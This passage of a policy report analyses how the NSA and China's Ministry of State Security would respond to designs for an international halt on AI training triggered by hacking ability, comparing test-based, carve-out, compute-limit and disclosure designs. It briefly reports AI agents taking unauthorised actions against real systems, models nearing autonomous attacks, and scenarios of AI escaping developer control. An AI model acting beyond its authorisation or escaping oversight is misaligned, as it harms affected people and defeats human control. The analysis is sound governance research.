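The administration could have chosen a civilian agency to judge the models. Defense One (2026) reported that in May the administration was still debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee the tests. Representative Jim Himes argued that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. That is a good argument for letting the NSA use the models, but it does not show that the NSA should also judge them. In April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and Commerce's testing office already had Mythos Preview, while CISA did not.

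The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been publishing some of its evaluations. Budd cites a Wall Street Journal report, dated a week after the order, that the center had been told to stop. He asked the White House to let the center keep working alongside the NSA and to publish what it could.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the two can choose those partners together. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval and does not provide for stopping a training run. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that the White House accepted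 the companies' request to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference.

A high score could still affect a model's release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the June export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 to selected customers, and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide launch. The centre is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, but the events it lists are public. They show how much pressure the government can apply, but they all happened before the framework was ready, so they do not show what a finding under the new benchmark leads to. The models that the NSA and the rest of the administration later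 rejected or pulled back might show this, but VandeHei, who compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", does not name them.

The administration has not released the framework, the threshold or the list of covered models. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce key ones despite a September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages that identify partners cleared to receive models early.

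Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions would help attackers measure their own tools, and models could learn the answers. It is harder to see why the government must hide what happens to a developer whose model crosses the threshold, or how that developer can appeal. Five Democratic senators asked about both on 3 August. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". If the government used the same process to order a halt, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA's director had applied the threshold, changed it or ignored it.

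The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The process would not apply to such a model even if it crossed the threshold.

### The NSA's request for "all the models"

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," and said that the agency would use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through its maker's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

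A national security directive in June told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Defense One relays a New York Times report from August that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Russian website SecurityLab made a less cautious version of this claim the same month. If the Times report is right, the agency that judges how dangerous a model is at hacking was also assessing how useful it would be against foreign targets.

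### British and Chinese testers

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department and publishes its test scores along with the number of attempts, the computing budget and each test's weaknesses. It has some ties to the intelligence agencies. It built its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and British intelligence agencies got access to Mythos Preview through the institute. Its findings lead to advice for businesses but don't result in orders for developers.

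The institute also needs American companies to keep sending it models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents these companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently has not stopped all sharing, since the institute published results for two OpenAI models in December.

Much less is known about Chinese testing. In CAICT's October test, which 360's Tulongfeng passed, the ability to find flaws counts as a mark of quality, not a sign of danger. No public Chinese document appears to set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must stop training.

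| Country | Who tests | Connection to a security service | What the public can see | What a high score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | The NSA is one | The order, but not the threshold or results | Early government access, and possibly limits on release |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Works with part of GCHQ | Scores, methods and known weaknesses | Advice to businesses |
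| China | CAICT, for products that find flaws | Helps oversee a database whose reports may reach the Ministry of State Security | At least one product that passed | A pass for the product |

### When an agency would report what it found

Suppose an agency's testers find a new hacking ability in a model, and announcing it would start a halt. The agency gains *V* by keeping quiet, mostly because it can expect a better model next year. But there is a probability *p* that somebody else will use the same ability to cause a loss *L*. An agency that weighs its gain against the expected loss will report the ability only when *p* × *L* is greater than *V*.

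If *V* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the agency reports when the probability is above 1 per cent. But most of the loss would fall on hospitals, companies and people abroad, as it did with WannaCry. If the agency counts only a tenth of the loss, *L* falls to 100 and the agency reports only when the probability is above 10 per cent.

At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss to everyone is 50, five times what the agency gains by silence. But the agency counts the loss as only 5, half its gain, so it stays silent. This can happen without its officials lying about the test, if they care more about their own mission than about other people's computers. The numbers are invented, but the agency will wait too long whenever it counts all of its own gain and only part of everyone else's loss.

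Under the present order, the NSA has a reason to set a low threshold for calling a model "covered". That label does not stop the model's training, and it gives the government a route to private access for up to 30 days. If the same finding started a halt, the agency would have a reason to set the threshold high. Its record under the current framework will therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave as the judge of a halt.

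The agency's defenders can fairly point to its expertise and its own stake in defence. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them, and the NSA describes the work of its AI security centre as bringing "a hacker mindset to defense". A neutral tester without those skills could miss a dangerous ability, which would be no better than concealing it. The NSA also has to protect military and classified networks, so it would suffer some of the loss itself. If it counted 300 of the 1,000, it would report once the probability reached about 3.3 per cent, instead of 10.

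The NSA sometimes gives warnings that could reduce the intelligence it collects. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes one example, a December call to change encryption. But the agency had learned of the encryption weaknesses behind that call from AI companies. A better test of its candour would be a flaw or ability that only its own staff had found.

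The NSA could also run the tests and leave the decision to others. When American officials decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret, departments that do no spying, such as Commerce and the Treasury, have a vote. Executive Order 14409 gives outsiders less influence. CISA can only advise the NSA's director on which models to cover, and the order does not list the Treasury or Commerce among those the director must consult about this.

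### What foreign inspectors could see

An international halt would also require each country to know what its rival was doing. Most proposals for checking this rely on detecting large training runs. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the buildings that house them need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Inspectors could also trace chip sales.

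Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a more precise method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer would hand over a record of how it trained the model. The inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check that it produced those snapshots. The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so a country that hid a large stock of them could still cheat.

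None of this would reveal an agency using a finished model inside a classified building. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the Zero Energy network used only about $50 of computing. Satellites could not detect work on that scale, and it would be hard to pick out from a data centre's other tasks. Using a finished model would not break a halt either, since a halt stops only training. Hacking results could still improve during a halt, because the same model achieved more with a larger budget in the British tests. An agency could also fine-tune a model on its own exploits. This small amount of extra training would break a strict halt, but it would also be hard to detect.

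Inspectors could check whether a state was obeying a halt far more easily than whether a halt was due. They could check a limit on the size of training runs because outsiders can estimate the chips and electricity involved. To check a limit on hacking ability, someone would have to test the models themselves, and a state could keep its most capable model in a building that no foreigner may enter.

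China would have no reason to trust a classified American benchmark. It would have to take the NSA director's word that a Chinese model had crossed a secret threshold, because the NSA would not show China the questions, especially if they came from the agency's stockpile. The two countries could test models together on fresh software, but both would then learn of every zero-day the models found. They would have to report each one to the software's maker at once, or each country would suspect the other of using it.

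Open-weight models are an exception, because a rival can download them and run its own tests. Commerce's testing office published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, as Budd notes. Such testing works only for models whose weights developers choose to release.

### The US-China dialogue of autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, because officials could explain that the attack was not deliberate. It would be much less useful for monitoring the security services, because neither the NSA nor the Ministry of State Security is likely to report an intrusion it ordered.

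The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump mentioned a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account included a call to keep AI "always under human control". Neither government appears to have announced shared tests, inspections or a level of hacking ability at which both would stop training.

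The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. Even a written commitment would hardly affect the search for vulnerabilities, because an officer could approve every target while a model found the flaws and wrote the exploits.

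## Which trigger designs leave room for security services

A security service asked to accept a halt will want to know whether it can keep its existing models and exploits, and whether it must reveal secrets. Others will want to know whether the halt would still stop developers from training more dangerous models. Exempting the service's work from the rules is the easiest way to get its support, but the halt may then stop very little.

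### A public test of vulnerability discovery

Under this design, a civilian body publishes a test of how well AI models find vulnerabilities, along with a score that triggers a halt. Developers submit their new models, and everyone stops training once a model reaches the score.

AI companies' own safety rules offer some wording for such a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which companies promise extra precautions. Several of these levels mention zero-days. Amazon's is reached when a model would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation beyond what public tools already allow. Google's refers more vaguely to "sufficient uplift" for attacks that cause severe harm. Jackson and colleagues found no universally accepted set of thresholds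 and consider many existing ones poorly grounded in evidence.

Amazon's wording would make a poor trigger for a halt because it compares each model with what the public can already use. Once one company releases a model that finds zero-days, the next such model adds little to what is public, so the limit rises with every release. A fixed score avoids this problem, but Mythos Preview was already finding zero-days in every major operating system in April 2026, so negotiators would have to set the score above existing models or start the halt at once.

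*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty close to this design. The treaty would cover models trained with a large amount of computing. Government AI safety institutes would examine these models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of human control, the government would have to make the developer pause work on that model. Because the treaty would pause models individually, a general halt would need an extra clause.

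The treaty would "ideally" cover military and civilian models in both the public and private sectors. The word "ideally" suggests that Scholefield and colleagues expect some governments to refuse. If a government did refuse, any of its agencies that trained its own model would never have to submit it.

A company facing a halt would also be quick to dispute a high score. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that passing a test of a dangerous ability doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, though failing it probably means the model is safe in that respect. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would convince a policymaker, then designing the test to produce it. For hacking, testers could ask people with no security training to break into a realistic, defended network, some with the model's help and some without.

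The tester also needs the power to act on the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers AI rules outside the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's can act on what it finds.

An American service would have little reason to object to the test itself, because testers can use planted flaws or flaws that makers have already patched, and the service would not have to reveal its own. A halt would still deny it the next model, though it might accept that while American companies lead. A Chinese service would want the score that triggers a halt set high enough for Chinese companies to catch up before any company reached it.

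Both services could avoid the test by not submitting a state-trained model. A company could also train its model to refuse hacking tasks, submit it with those safeguards on, and remove them later for a government customer. Testers would need a version without safeguards, as Britain's AI Security Institute had for its tests of OpenAI's models.

### A classified test run by the services

If security services ran the test themselves, they could use flaws from their own stockpiles without showing them to outsiders. The NSA already runs a classified benchmark, but a high score on it does not trigger a halt. The NSA would probably prefer this to a public test because it would control the questions, the results and the timing. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) would probably like its own test for the same reasons, and could also use it to hide how far behind Chinese models were.

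Neither service would trust the other's results, so a treaty would have to specify whose report triggers a halt. Suppose each service would honestly report a dangerous result half the time, and the two decide independently. A halt would then start in one case out of four if the treaty requires both reports, and in three out of four if either report is enough.

Letting either service start a halt is therefore much safer, but it means the country that is behind in AI can stop its rival whenever it likes. The obvious remedy is to make the service that calls for a halt show its evidence to a joint panel. That evidence might include unpatched vulnerabilities, so the service would have to choose between revealing them and not calling for a halt.

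Civilian officials with security clearances could watch the test and report independently to their own government. Scholefield and colleagues cite a similar recommendation by Merlin Stein and others that public auditors with clearances handle tests for the most serious risks. Such officials would make it harder for the NSA to hide a result from the White House but would do little to reassure China.

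### A carve-out for state use

A carve-out would exempt national security bodies from the halt. Governments have already written similar exemptions into AI law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

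Civilian AI law would give negotiators little to build on even without these exclusions. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions. Ninety restrict how people use AI, and only 24 restrict what it can do. None prohibits offensive cyber capability or sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The survey left out military AI, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant rules may lie inside national security exemptions. Many countries criminalize hacking, but those laws apply to the person who breaks in and do not limit a model's capabilities.

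The effect of an exemption for security services depends on whether it covers training new models or only using existing ones. If it covered only use, the NSA could keep running Mythos while Anthropic stopped training a successor. If it covered training, Anthropic could keep training models for the NSA alone, and the public would know least about the most capable models.

A company might exploit a broad exemption that uses the word "exclusively," as the European law does. A halt with the same wording would bind a model sold to both banks and the NSA, but not one built for the NSA alone. Developers would then have a reason to move their most advanced work into secret government projects. As soon as the halt ended, researchers could apply what they had learned there to the company's commercial models.

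An American service would welcome a broad exemption. China's MSS would insist on the same terms, and its exemption could cover much of the Chinese industry, since any company that supplies the MSS's vulnerability database could claim to be doing state work. Each country would assume that the other was using the exemption to train as fast as it could, which is the race the halt was meant to stop.

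### A stop on training that leaves existing models in use

This design lets everyone keep using finished models but forbids training better ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of AI far more intelligent than people, and it would limit how much further people may train the models they already have.

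The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic calculations a computer chip performs. It forbids further training of an old model above 10²³ FLOP, requires approval above 10²², and allows anything smaller without permission. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. An agency could therefore spend a week training a model on its own exploits without telling anyone. Negotiators would have to decide whether several such runs on one model count as one. If they don't, the agency could start another run the following week.

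Scher and colleagues allowed the use of old models partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that if someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm, governments would also have to control its use. Models have since become much better at hacking, and halting training would leave that ability available to everyone who uses them.

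The NSA and the MSS would both keep their tools, but they would disagree about what counts as stopping. The NSA would probably prefer that every developer stay at its current level, which would preserve American companies' lead of about seven months, as estimated by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The MSS would prefer a ceiling at the level of the best existing model, so that Chinese companies could train until they reached it. Inspectors would then have to test the models' abilities to confirm that these companies had stopped there.

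The "breakout time" approach leaves the services less room. It is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, the limit is set so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would still need a specified time to reach dangerous abilities. A September 2026 proposal puts that time at two to three years, so that governments would have about a year to respond even if the estimate were badly wrong. The dangerous abilities it covers are fully automated AI research and help with biological weapons, not the discovery of software flaws.

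Existing models shorten the breakout time because they help researchers build their successors. The September proposal would therefore require destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models at the time. It makes no exception for a state's own copies, and an exception would defeat its purpose, since a government could break out at least as quickly as a company. The NSA would lose models it already uses, so it would probably fight this proposal harder than a halt to training alone. The MSS might object less, as long as American agencies lost more than it did.

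### A trigger on autonomous attack or loss of control

A halt could start when a model can attack well-defended systems without human help, or when models begin to escape their developers' control, rather than when a model can find vulnerabilities. Until then, a security service could keep getting models that are better at finding flaws and writing exploits. It would therefore have less to lose by honestly reporting a dangerous result than if finding vulnerabilities triggered the halt.

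The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, proposes that governments agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be able to do. Schwab and colleagues report that its organisers found agreement on six areas, including loss of control, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. The Call also proposes that independent experts test models before release and that an international body audit and certify compliance. By early December 2026, governments did not appear to have reached such an agreement.

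The Call's organisers evidently mean to restrain governments as well as companies, because they also give mass surveillance as an example of a red line. But a test before release would miss a model that an agency trains and never releases. To cover such models, governments would have to let auditors examine models used only inside intelligence agencies.

National rules on loss of control offer no common definition that a trigger could use. Schwab and colleagues' survey includes four examples, no two of which share a threshold. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and an off switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, while the EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

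A loosely worded trigger might already have started a halt. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real people or systems. OpenAI's results on the Zero Energy network suggest that models are also close to being able to carry out attacks autonomously. No security team was defending that network, so negotiators could still set the trigger at a successful attack on an actively defended one.

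American agencies would probably find this trigger easier to accept than one based on discovery, because they value reliable exploits and a model that improvises is a risk to them. But an agency short of staff would still want models that could run whole operations. Chinese agencies are more willing to risk detection, so the Ministry of State Security may value such models more and object more strongly to the trigger.

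If the rule covered how people use a model, an agency could evade it by having an officer approve each step. In the British institute's 32-step test attack, an officer could approve every step in minutes while the model did all the difficult work. A rule about what the model can do would close this loophole, because testers could remove the officer and see whether the attack still succeeded.

Even with this trigger, a halt would stop all training of more capable models. Hacking ability seems to improve along with general ability, so models will probably get better at finding vulnerabilities and at attacking autonomously at about the same time. The services might gain only a few months of extra progress, and the halt would begin with more dangerous models in use.

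### A limit on training compute

A limit on computing power needs no hacking test. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues start regulating models at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

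The MIRI draft applies its limits to governments as well as companies. It names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exceptions, but not military or intelligence work. Its technical body could approve other activities it considered safe, though the United States and China could each veto the decision.

The two countries would also send inspectors to every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either side's inspectors could refuse permission. Before such a run, the developer would have to give the technical body access to its training code and data. Under the draft, the body could rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreigners less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring.

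Those concessions change how inspectors watch the chips but leave what a developer must declare the same. If the NSA wanted to train a model on its exploits using more than 10²² FLOP, it would have to show those exploits to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. To keep them secret, the NSA would have to keep such training below that threshold, give it up or cheat.

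However, the draft also gives the intelligence services a large new job. Each country would check the other with its own spying capabilities, including "cyber" and signals collection, and the draft forbids either country to interfere with the other's monitoring. It also allows cyber operations, as a last resort, to sabotage a forbidden AI project. The NSA and the MSS would need working exploits for both the monitoring and the sabotage, which would give them a new reason to keep a stockpile.

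The draft does not explain whether it would count as interference if Chinese technicians found and patched a vulnerability that the NSA had used to check a Chinese data centre for forbidden training. The MSS could also use permission to monitor American AI companies as cover for stealing their models.

An American service might accept these terms. It would keep its existing models and gain a mission, and it would have to reveal little about its exploits as long as it avoided large training runs. China would get an equal place on the council that governs the agreement, but its companies would start from a weaker position. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site only if the council agrees unanimously, so either country could block a visit on its own territory. The other country would then have to decide whether to accept the refusal or act on its own evidence.

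Better training methods could also undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years, and a developer could train it without exceeding the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research on such methods, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spying to detect violations. A few researchers working on ordinary computers inside an intelligence agency would be among the hardest violators to catch.

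A service will also want to know how its government could leave the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke proposes a five-year agreement with a similar compute limit and a possible two-year extension. A new organisation would use that time to work out when training could safely resume. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

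Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. The short notice period would make a halt easier for both services to accept, but less reliable. A service that expected the agreement to end could spend the five years collecting exploits and hacking records, then train models on them as soon as training resumed.

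Finke also mentions direct limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but prefers limits that are easier to verify. His argument is about how governments relax or leave an agreement, and he proposes no exemption for their security services.

One possible condition he considers for resuming training is a period without serious AI incidents, but he warns that someone could stage incidents to keep the agreement in force. Intelligence services are unusually well equipped to do that. A service that benefited from the halt could launch a destructive attack with an old AI model and make it look like the work of criminals.

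### A halt joined to mandatory disclosure

A treaty could also require anyone who uses AI to find a vulnerability to report it to the software's maker by a fixed deadline. Makers could then repair old flaws without stronger models exposing new ones at the same time. The articles of the MIRI draft don't include this requirement, so negotiators would have to add it to one of the other triggers.

If the duty applied to governments, it would restrict the services more than any other design except one that took away their existing models. Suppose an agency keeps 50 flaws a year and finds 40 of them with AI. Under the duty, it could keep only ten. By the earlier formula, its stockpile would eventually shrink to a fifth of its former size, however quickly it loses flaws. The NSA could no longer ask the Equities Review Board to let it keep a flaw that its models had found, even one that gave access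 to a hostile army's computers.

China's two-day reporting rule would strengthen the NSA's objections. If American companies and agencies had to tell software makers about every flaw found with AI, many of those reports would reach the Chinese state before patches were ready. The MSS might welcome this duty for American companies while opposing it for itself. Negotiators could ask China to suspend its rule for flaws reported under the treaty.

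Cheating would be easy, because a vulnerability doesn't show whether a person or a model found it. An agency could find a flaw with a model, have an analyst confirm it by reading the code, and record it as a human discovery. Inspectors could catch this only by reading the agency's AI records, which would also reveal which software it was searching and perhaps its targets. A rule that also covered human discoveries would close this loophole, but neither service would accept it because it would end the stockpile.

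A narrower duty that bound only companies would be much easier to agree on. The NSA could still keep the flaws it found, but would lose the use of them sooner as companies reported the same ones. This duty would achieve little unless software makers got help with repairs, because more reports alone would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source projects.

### How nuclear test bans won over the American weapons establishment

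American presidents have previously had to persuade the security establishment to accept limits on its tools. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would support the treaty only with four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-equipped weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union. President Kennedy promised all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

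President Clinton tried a similar bargain in the 1990s for a treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions. His government promised the weapons laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for supercomputers, experiments and other work to keep old warheads reliable without exploding them. It also said the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the country needed to test a crucial weapon. These commitments helped win over the laboratories' leaders, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

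Governments could offer security services a similar bargain on AI. The services could keep existing models, receive money for analysts and defensive research, maintain computers on which training could resume, and lead the search for violators. The MIRI draft already assigns them that last task.

The 1963 bargain also shows how such concessions can weaken a treaty. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before, as its weapons laboratories moved their work underground. Scher and colleagues point out that negotiators left underground tests out of the ban because those tests were hard to detect. A halt on AI that exempted secret government training would repeat that concession by allowing the activity the halt was supposed to stop.

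An AI halt would be harder than the halt to nuclear testing for several reasons. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, while a forbidden training run can look much like a data centre's ordinary work. The American government also paid for the weapons laboratories and could fund other work there to replace tests. The leading AI models are trained by private companies, which would lose customers and investors that a larger NSA budget could not replace. Engineers can also maintain an old warhead for decades without testing it, but an exploit may stop working after the next software update, so permission to keep existing tools is less useful to a hacking agency than it was to the nuclear laboratories.

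### How the seven designs compare

| Design | Does the service keep what it has? | Must it reveal secrets? | Does the halt still stop dangerous development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of vulnerability discovery | Yes | No, if testers use planted or patched flaws | Yes for models that developers submit, but not for secret state models |
| Classified test run by the services | Yes | Not at home, but a rival would demand the evidence | Only if a service reports results that cost it the next model |
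| Carve-out for state use | Yes, and it may get better models | No | No if the exemption covers training; largely yes if it covers only use |
| Stop on training, with existing models usable | Yes, unless a breakout-time rule destroys the best models | Few, unless inspectors check its own training | It stops new models, but existing ones can still hack |
| Trigger on autonomous attack or loss of control | Yes | Some, if auditors examine its private models | Yes, but later, after hacking ability has grown further |
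| Limit on training compute | Yes | Where its large groups of chips are, and its data for larger training runs | Yes for large runs, as long as better training methods do not undermine the limit |
| Halt joined to mandatory disclosure | It keeps its models but not the flaws they find | Yes, if the duty binds governments | That depends on the trigger; the duty only helps makers repair flaws |
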